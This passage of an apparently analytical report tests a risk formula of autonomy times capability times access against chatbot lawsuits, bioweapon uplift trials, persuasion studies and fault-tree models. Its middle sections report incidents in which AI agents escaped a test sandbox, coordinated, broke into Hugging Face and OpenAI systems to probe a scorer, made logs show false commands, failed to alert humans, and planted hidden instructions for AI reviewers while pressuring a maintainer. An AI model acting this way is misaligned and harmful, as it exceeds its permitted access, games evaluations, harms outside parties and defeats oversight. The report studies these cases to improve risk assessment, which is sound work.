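The reply is right that narrow systems have ceilings, but those ceilings can be very high, and speed, connections and copies all raise them. Its stronger point is that narrow systems are easier to stop. The router could not hide its trades, open an account with another broker or persuade an engineer to leave it running. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but had not linked it to anything that would stop the orders. At the average pace of that morning, the router would have passed the limit in about a second. An automatic cut-off at that point would have prevented almost all the loss, because every unwanted trade had to go through the same router. With a general system,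 a cut-off on one route protects only against harms that take that route, and the designers would have to find the other routes themselves.

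## General systems that only answer: chatbots

Unlike Knight's router, which acted alone and could do only one thing, a chatbot can discuss almost any subject but does nothing until somebody writes to it. A passive system here means one that replies to a person and has no tools, so it can't send email, run code or open a web page. It rates 0 for autonomy and 0 for access, so both the product and the minimum give it a risk of zero, however capable it is.

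People can still come to harm through its replies. A user may act on a bad answer, a malicious user may act on a good one, and a persuasive answer may change what somebody believes or does. (Most commercial chatbots now have some tools as well, but none of these harms depends on them.)

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at 16. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopedia article, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in his parents. Fortune (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, and that the company put engagement ahead of his safety.

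The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges negligence, wrongful death, and strict product liability for a defective design and a failure to warn. OpenAI denies that it is to blame. Metz, reporting for Bloomberg, quotes the family's lawyer, who called the company's filing "disturbing" for arguing that Adam had broken the terms of use. The two sides disagree about how much of the outcome to attribute to the system and how much to its user, and the same question makes a passive system hard to score.

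All of these are allegations. The case was still going on in March 2026, and no verdict or settlement appears to have followed. The number of similar suits has grown. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California brought several of them together in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to halt a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT was at fault. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits.

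Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another recent suit, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off her anti-seizure medication before she died. ChatGPT had no way to change her dose itself, but she could act on the schedule it allegedly gave her.

### A small share of a very large number

Lawsuits can't show how common such conversations are. In October 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that, in a given week, 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, and The Decoder did the multiplication:

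800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

The total for a year could be from 1.2 million people, if the same people have these conversations every week, to about 62 million, if they are different people each week.

The estimate is rough, because even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when it looks for something rare. If the detector wrongly flagged six out of every 10,000 ordinary users, about 480,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. OpenAI accepts some false alarms so that it misses fewer real cases, and warns that its figures may change a lot as its methods improve.

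A bigger limitation is that the figure counts people who seem to be in danger, not people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, and a good reply may have helped some of them to stay alive. An estimate of the harm needs two more numbers:

People harmed per week = users × share in crisis × chance of a harmful reply × chance that the reply changes what the person does

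Nobody knows the last two. If each were 1%, the result would be 120 people a week, or 12 if harmful replies were ten times rarer. There is no comparison group of similar people who talked to someone else or to nobody, so it is uncertain even whether ChatGPT increases or reduces suicide overall.

OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced substandard replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. On deliberately difficult test conversations, 91% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 77%. The clinicians who helped to judge replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so the standard is somewhat imprecise. The 65% reduction is still large, but the number of substandard replies would return to its earlier level if ChatGPT had 2.9 times as many users in crisis.

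The formula is a product, but it replaces the system's autonomy and access with the number of people who use the system and what they do next.

### Help for a malicious user

A user may also want to do harm. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), against its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Separate software screens questions and answers and blocks a narrow class of dangerous ones. More than 100 security controls protect the model from theft, since a thief could run it without the screening.

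Anthropic applied these safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not determined that the model needed them, but its policy requires them unless it can establish that a model is far enough below a threshold of dangerous capability. The requirement applies even if the model's autonomy and access are low. This is closer to the highest-factor rule than to multiplying the factors, and it makes sense if someone might already have the laboratory and the motive.

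Researchers test how much a chatbot would help that person by running uplift trials, in which one group works with a chatbot and another works without one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the main ones. In Anthropic's own trial, people with Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it, and the figure for Sonnet 4, released at the same time, was 1.70. Two trials in which people worked in a laboratory had only eight and ten participants. The first found no evidence that a chatbot helped. The second had results that favoured the chatbot group, but it was too small to be conclusive.

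*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting five tasks that together model the making of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots ran without the software that screens for dangerous requests.

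On the main measure, completing the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with chatbots succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The chatbot group did slightly better on other measures. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more of its members reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A chatbot might therefore have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

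Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish, but hardly anyone did. With so few finishers, a trial of this size would have detected a true doubling of the odds of finishing only about 36% of the time. The null result is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect in 2025 but poor evidence against a moderate one.

The trial's result may also be out of date. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026) went through the participants' transcripts with colleagues and found another reason: the chatbots often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If wrong answers held the novices back, the same trial might come out differently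 today.

Chatbots seem to help far more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Reflection, an AI company, reports a smaller comparison in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which novices planned a project on paper with help from either its Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3.

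| Trial | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of help |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | Leaned towards the chatbot group, too small to tell |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory | 5.2% finished with chatbots, 6.6% without |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | 57 | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate with chatbots |
| Reflection | Small | Written plan | Not statistically significant |

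Unlike the others, Reflection asked how much Beam adds to what Kimi K3 already offers. Even a clear null result would mean only that Beam adds little to Kimi K3, which might already offer a lot.

None of these trials measures the whole risk. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and their participants had no wish to hurt anyone. A real attacker would need a laboratory, materials and the intent to do harm. If an attacker already has all three and a chatbot makes success 1.4 times as likely, the risk from that person rises by 40%, even though the chatbot has no autonomy or access. If the attacker can't get a laboratory, the risk is zero with or without the chatbot. So multiplying the factors works rather well here, provided a zero means that the attacker lacks something, not that the chatbot does.

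The attacker's skill matters as well. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from chatbots than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can better judge the answers. That would be an interaction between the system's capability and the user's, and a trial that recruits only novices can't detect it.

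### Persuasion in a conversation and in ordinary use

A system needs to do even less to persuade someone, because the person's change of mind is itself the effect. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with several kinds of skilled persuader. In the last experiment, people had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A control group chatted about something unrelated. On average, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues first described the AI as nearly three times as effective, though these figures make it slightly more than three times.

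The canvassers knew the cause well, since their firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. But they were typing to strangers, which may not be what they do best. Speed also gave the AI an advantage. In an earlier experiment on political opinions, its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

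The effects faded. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on a new decision to donate. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect was 12.9 points immediately after the conversation and 1.9 points when the researchers asked again five to ten months later.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot changes people's opinions when it argues only if the subject comes up. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever that policy came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, compared with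 21 for the single open conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. That is a real benefit of passivity, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate it. The covert chatbot had to hide its purpose as well as wait for the topic to come up, and either constraint could have weakened its effect. The gap was also narrower on a finer scale of attitudes, about 11 to 1.

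Campaigns have run into the same difficulty when they contact voters first. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that had a chatbot text voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, if the chatbot texted 100,000 voters, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay that long. Even if it changed the minds of 21% of those who stayed, as the open conversation did in the experiment, it would win over only 36 to 71 people.

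Tadepalli also argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect on election results, noting that Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising and did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence than the reply rate, because a party's advertising can win a few votes while the party loses others for many other reasons. The reply rate shows that most people never read far enough for the quality of the argument to matter.

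### Scoring the system together with its user

In each of these cases, the person supplies what the chatbot lacks:

| Harm | From the chatbot | From the person | What may still prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user follows dangerous advice | The advice | The decision and the means to act on it | The user's doubts, a relative, a doctor |
| A malicious user makes a weapon | Technical help | The motive, the laboratory and the work | Lack of skill or materials, the police |
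| A user is persuaded of something | The arguments | Attention, then money or a vote | Ignoring the chatbot or arguing back |

A passive system has zero autonomy and access by itself, but the system and its user together have a good deal of both. Leaving a property out, as Scientist AI's designers propose, rests on four premises, and the one that fails here is that nobody else supplies the property. This is to be expected with a chatbot, because people ask it for advice in order to act on the answer.

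An assessor can keep the product and rate the pair instead:

Risk = capability × share of suggestions the person carries out × the person's access

Suppose a chatbot rates 0.9 for capability, its user carries out half of what it suggests, and the user's access rates 0.6. The risk is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27, compared with zero using only the chatbot's own ratings. The same chatbot therefore gets a different score with each user. A nurse who asks about drug doses has access that a schoolchild lacks, so a company that can't tell which of them is using the chatbot has to plan for both.

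Defenders of passive systems can fairly argue that the person who decides whether to act on an answer is also a safeguard. People take time to act, so they may reconsider, or someone else may notice. They may also forget the advice, misunderstand it, find it too much trouble, or ask a friend who tells them it is nonsense. An agent that carries out its own suggestions lacks these checks.

How much protection this gives depends on the kind of harm. Someone who is already suicidal may be in no state to judge a bad reply, and if the Raines' allegations are true, the chatbot also discouraged their son from turning to people who might have judged its replies for him. A malicious user won't refuse dangerous help, so the protection comes from the user's own incompetence, which matters less as the chatbot's advice improves.

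Ordinary users can also be poor judges of what they read. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people's sense that the chatbot had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which every participant discussed a matter of opinion with an AI, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. The topics were trivial, and people may argue back more about something they care about.

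A slow pace per user also offers less protection when there are many users. If a million people each act on a chatbot's advice once a week, together they take about 100 actions a minute. They won't all make the same mistake, but a faulty update could reach all of them at once, as one did with Waymo's cars.

Figures for how often people go along with an AI vary widely. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, while 98.3% of the voters who got the campaign's text messages didn't reply. If a chatbot's passivity lowers risk by the share of suggestions that people don't act on, these figures imply reductions of about 14% and at least 98%. People who ask a chatbot for help with their own problems, which neither group was doing, probably fall somewhere in between.

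## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: agents that gained access they were not given

A chatbot has whatever access its user has, because the user carries out its suggestions. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI gained access without a person's help. They were taking a hacking test in what the company thought were isolated environments. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, whose platform AI developers use to share models and data.

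The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the same day as their report.

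### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that the agents had no direct internet access and their only network connection was to an internal service for installing software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its released models from hacking, to measure the agents' full skill.

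ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. But on 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also reached the open internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, taking control of some servers and obtaining a limited amount of private data.

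Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster (a group of linked computers). A security alert that day led OpenAI to discover what they had been doing. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and colleagues used AI software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period. The software classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer, which was the main goal for about 60. Roughly 30 were mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These counts are approximate because the software ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its classifications closely.

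The break-in was unnecessary even for cheating. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents often noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. Some refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a human, and at most six that considered it.

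### Access that grew during the test

Nobody approved the agents' individual steps, so their autonomy was high from the start. Access was the factor that changed, growing from one software service to the other agents, then to the internet, Hugging Face's servers and finally OpenAI's research cluster.

Since May, agents had been finding ways to communicate and reach the internet during training. In early July, OpenAI tried to reverse part of this by rebuilding the software service, which erased the old messages, and blocking a route that agents had used to gain control of it. The first agents in Wijk and colleagues' records started at about 9 p.m. on 7 July, and some were communicating again by 5 p.m. the next day. If someone had rated the agents' access as zero after the repair, that rating would have been out of date by then.

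The number of agents also mattered. Wijk and colleagues say only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If there were 20,000, and each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed was 86%. An assessor who tested a single agent would almost certainly not have seen it get out. Once one agent found a way out and shared it, the others could use it without the skill or luck needed to find it themselves.

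Sharing also made the agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar skill probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. Liu and colleagues' framework gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member, so it wouldn't account for this gain.

### Why doubling capability can quadruple risk

In the product a × c × x, risk is proportional to capability as long as access, x, stays fixed. A model that is twice as capable is then twice as risky. But suppose a more capable agent also gains more access, in proportion to its capability:

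x = k × c

Here k is how much access the agent gains for each unit of capability, and better isolation lowers it. Substituting this into the product gives

Risk = a × c × (k × c) = a × k × c²

Capability now counts twice, once for what the agent can do with its access and once for how much access it obtains. Doubling capability therefore quadruples the risk. The table compares three ways of entering access, with autonomy at 0.8 and k at 1:

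| Capability | Risk if the assessor enters 0 for access | Risk if access stays at 0.2 | Risk if access equals capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.128 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.512 |

The last two columns start with the same risk, but by the bottom row one is four times the other. An assessor who measured the weakest model correctly but assumed that access would stay the same would underestimate the strongest model's risk by three-quarters.

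The column of zeros is worse, because an assessor who enters 0 for access when a test environment has no internet connection gets zero risk for every model, however good the model is at breaking out.

If the company also grants some access, g, the risk becomes a × c × (g + k × c). Doubling capability then more than doubles the risk but less than quadruples it.

The square also changes how much isolation a company needs. If access doesn't grow with capability, a company that doubles its model's capability can keep the risk steady by halving access. If access does grow with capability, the company has to make isolation four times as effective, reducing k from 1 to 0.25. A smaller improvement to the sandbox (an isolated environment for running an agent) can still leave the company with more risk than before.

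Access may jump once a model is capable enough to break out, rather than grow in proportion to capability, which is only the simplest assumption. Suppose that access is 0 for any model with a capability below 0.5, and 0.8 for any model above it. The risk is then 0 at capabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, and 0.512 at 0.8. A company could test two generations of models, find no problem with either, and then face a large risk from the third.

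Greater capability might also increase autonomy by helping an agent avoid oversight. At OpenAI, some agents learned to make their records show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the records they examined, though only as small and obvious tests. If autonomy also rose in proportion to capability, risk would rise with the cube of capability, so doubling capability would multiply risk by eight.

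One incident can't establish which of these curves is right. OpenAI reports that as agents used more reasoning effort, some tried increasingly risky strategies, which fits the idea that access grows with ability. Comparing the models is less informative. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, but these shares don't show which model was more likely to break out unless we know how many copies of each took the test. OpenAI also describes the research model as highly persistent, so the two models may have differed in persistence as much as in skill.

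### A test with the internet switched on

Later the same month, agents misbehaved in a test run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI had given these agents internet access from the start. Its *Incident Report* explains that it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they could do for someone who misused them.

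The incident took place between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the submission contained hidden instructions for any AI assistant that reviewed it. Another Mythos 5 agent deliberately published its own account credentials so that other agents taking the test could use them. According to AISI's technical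 paper, which Willison quotes, the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

The agents didn't need to break out here, so the fact that access grows with capability can't explain what they did. All 122 runs used highly capable agents with internet access and nobody approving each step, so differences in the ratings for autonomy, capability and access can't explain why agents took unsanctioned actions in only 8% of runs. To predict that figure, the product would need another term for how likely an agent is to misuse the access it has.

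Poor instructions might account for some of this misuse. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its account of the technical report that AISI hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. One agent reasoned that it was probably dealing with the real GitHub, where the project was hosted, but apparently still concluded that the project's developers were part of the test.

In the paper that Willison quotes, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the model thought they were part of the test, clearer instructions might prevent much of this behaviour. If it knew they were real, its developer would have to make it less inclined to attack them, which could lower the risk without reducing its capability or access.

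After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. By comparison, halving both capability and access would divide the product of autonomy, capability and access by only four. But a hundredfold reduction might not be enough for a very large group of agents. If one agent in 100 would otherwise break out, a group of 20,000 would contain 200 such agents. A hundredfold reduction would still leave two, and one could be enough to find the way out.

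### Was the product wrong, or only the zero?

The agents still needed access, since they couldn't have taken data from Hugging Face without reaching its servers, and the attack on the company ended when it shut them out. On this reading, the product model is correct because access was necessary, and the mistake was to estimate access as zero.

An estimate of zero access can be wrong even if the agent does nothing to gain access. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anyone who rated access from the written description of the test would have entered 0, but the true value was much higher before Claude took its first step.

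After the Hugging Face break-in, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating whatever runs code and monitoring credentials, which was good advice long before AI agents existed. It describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but not its methods. If so, better isolation is the right remedy, as treating risk as the product of autonomy, capability and access also implies.

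This is a good defence of the formula, but it gives up the formula's most convenient use, which is to let an assessor ignore capability when access will stay at zero. After July 2026, nobody can know that a skilled hacking agent's access will stay at zero without first asking how skilled it is. Access and capability are correlated, as Cox warned the factors in the terrorism formula can be, so the assessor again needs a conditional estimate. The assessor should enter the access that this model could have by the end of the run, given its skill, the number of copies and the time available.

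OpenAI's agents also had a little access from the start, because they could install software. A fair rating might have been 0.02. Multiplied by 0.8 for autonomy and 0.9 for capability, that gives a risk of about 0.014, which still looks reassuring. If access then rose to 0.9, the risk would be 0.65, or 45 times as high. Replacing the zero with a small number therefore doesn't help if the number still describes only the access the company granted.

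### Apollo's proposal to limit everything around the model

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends managing a model mainly by limiting its surroundings. It names three things to control. The deployment context is what the system is used for and the environment it runs in. Affordances are its resources and opportunities for affecting the world. Permissions are what its operators authorise it to do with those affordances. Affordances and permissions together make up most of what this report calls access.

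These limits are attractive because a company can set them today, while researchers still struggle to measure what a model can do and how it is inclined to behave. Apollo Research says that its approach "largely circumvents unresolved questions about capabilities". In the product formula, the approach would keep x low so that nobody needs a precise value for c.

The Hugging Face incident supports the distinction between affordances and permissions. OpenAI permitted its agents to install software, but the service they used to install it also let them do things nobody had intended, so an assessor who read only the list of permissions would have missed the danger.

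The break-in also shows that restrictions are weak if nothing enforces them. The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw, and one noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, but many went ahead anyway. An unenforced instruction may make misuse less likely, as ChatGPT's usual instructions seem to, but it doesn't reduce access to zero.

Affordances depend on capability, which is a harder problem for Apollo's proposal. A weak model could have used the same software service for years only to install software, but a model that could find unknown flaws in the service could use it to reach the internet. A company therefore can't list a system's affordances without knowing what the system can do, which is the question the proposal was meant to avoid.

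The proposal partly addresses this by having companies look for failures that could spread between connected systems. One method is red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. This could reveal an unintended route before an agent finds it, if the red team is at least as skilled as the agent. The proposal also treats AI research as a high-stakes setting, so it would have required extra care with OpenAI's research cluster. But a company would have to apply these checks to internal tests as well as to released products. OpenAI's strongest safeguards protected its customers, and it hadn't extended all of them to the evaluation in which the agents broke out.

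Since the incident, OpenAI has tied some of its precautions to capability. Automated monitors must now check the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in an evaluation or reinforcement learning. For its more capable Astra models, the rule covers all tool use. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

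## Scenario models that multiply within a path and add across paths

In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents' access depended on their capability, so rating the two separately gave the wrong answer. With chatbots, people could come to harm even though the system had no access. One way to deal with both problems is to list the ways a harm could happen, estimate each separately, and combine the results. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long assessed risk this way.

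### Working backwards from a harm

A fault tree starts with a harm and works back to its possible causes. If the harm needs several conditions at once, the modeller joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it.

If any one of several routes is enough to cause the harm, the tree joins them with an OR gate, and the modeller adds their probabilities. Suppose a storm has a 30% chance of bringing down a town's power line and a 20% chance of flooding its substation, and either would cause a blackout. Adding these gives 50%, which double-counts the storms that do both. If the two events are independent, 6% of storms do both, so the chance of a blackout is 44%. The either-suffices formula makes the same correction for any number of independent routes. Its inputs here are the probabilities of whole routes to a harm, instead of ratings for autonomy,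 capability and access.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses both gates and adds a third for attackers who can try only one route. In its example, a thief can smuggle data out through disguised network traffic or through an insider with a memory stick, but won't risk exposure by trying both. If the methods work 50% and 20% of the time, a thief who tried both would succeed 60% of the time. A thief who tries only one, and picks the better method 70% of the time, succeeds 41% of the time.

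### One system, three paths

Suppose a company has an agent that works unchecked on half its tasks, so its autonomy is 0.5. It has a 0.4 chance of being skilled enough to do serious damage (capability) and a 0.2 chance of being able to reach something worth damaging (access). There is also a 0.05 chance that a user misuses its advice, and a 0.1 chance that it makes a serious error. All of these numbers are invented. Harm can happen in three ways:

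- The agent does something harmful: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04.
- A user misuses its advice: 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02.
- The agent malfunctions: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01.

If the three paths are independent, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.069. The table shows the chance that remains when the company removes one factor completely.

| Factor removed | Harmful action | Misused advice | Malfunction | Total |
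|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.069 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Access | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Capability | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Simply multiplying autonomy, capability and access would give zero in each of the last three rows, but in a scenario model a zero removes only the paths that need the missing factor.

The last row is a little optimistic because a less skilled agent may also make more mistakes. If its error rate rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the malfunction path alone would give 0.05, and removing the agent's capability would reduce the risk much less than the table suggests.

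The paths aren't independent, because they share conditions. An agent that is unchecked and can reach something valuable is exposed to two paths at once. If the five underlying conditions are independent of one another, the exact probability is 0.064, while treating the paths as independent gives 0.069. The difference is small in this example but grows as the probabilities rise. Murray and colleagues account for the overlap by calculating shared conditions once, before combining the paths.

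The total probability of harm also doesn't show how much harm each path does. Suppose a harmful action costs $1 million, misused advice $10 million and a malfunction $100,000. The expected losses are $40,000, $200,000 and $1,000. Removing autonomy cuts the chance of harm by 71% but the expected loss by only 17%, because most of the expected loss comes from misused advice, which doesn't need autonomy.

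### A ransomware attack in nine steps

The organisation SaferAI has applied this approach to real threats. Its researchers argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) that a capability score is an input to a risk model, though developers often treat it as the output. A company can't learn from a high score on a hacking test who would attack, whom they would attack or how much damage they would do. A risk model has to connect the score to the damage, step by step. Touzet and colleagues add that published estimates tend to leave out how the probabilities of different steps depend on one another, which was also Cox's complaint about the terrorism formula.

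Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four numbers:

Yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product. In the model printed in full, a gang of about ten criminals attacks a business with 75 to 250 employees, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. Finding a target and preparing the tools almost always succeed. The other nine steps can fail, and the table gives their estimated chances of success without help from AI. The low and high figures are the ends of a 90% range.

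| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in through a flaw in a web-facing program | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Find the important systems and files | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gather the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep in contact with the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
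| Send the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Product of the nine | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |

The most likely values for the other factors are 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang per year, and $815,000 in ransom and recovery costs per successful attempt (after allowing for the 70% of victims who don't pay). Multiplying everything gives about $104 million a year. This is only a rough guide, because multiplying most likely values doesn't generally give the average outcome. Murray and colleagues instead run a simulation that repeatedly draws each number from its range, using the same expert's estimates for all the numbers in a draw. They then report the spread of results.

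To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given hacking task and every easier one. Nine cybersecurity specialists did this for the ransomware model, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different specialists. On the ransomware model, where both gave estimates, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the humans' estimates was sometimes more than ten times as large as the increase based on Claude's.

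The best AI of late 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine models, with the largest rise for amateur phishing. The estimates fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of that fall is an artefact, because Claude gave narrower ranges than the lopsided ones in the baseline and so left out some of the worst outcomes. No single factor explained most of the increase across the models. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They also estimated the damage for an AI that solves every task in their two benchmarks, and it was higher still. After a year of rapid progress, this higher estimate is probably the better guide to the present.

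### Where autonomy and access appear

Autonomy is not one of the four factors in the cyber models. An agent that works alone could raise the number of attempts by letting a gang attack more businesses, but the models have no separate term for whether a person approves the agent's actions.

The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI, and Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability of getting that access once safeguards become harder to evade. The models represent the AI's access to the victim's systems through steps such as breaking in, gaining administrator privileges and spreading to other machines. They therefore treat this access as something the attacker gains during the attack, with a probability that depends on skill. This fits the Hugging Face break-in much better than a rating fixed in advance does.

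The models would still not have covered that break-in, because each of them starts with a human attacker. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours kinds of attack that have happened before, and give an AI agent as an example of a new kind of attacker. They thought such cases would be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. The agents broke into Hugging Face seven months into that period.

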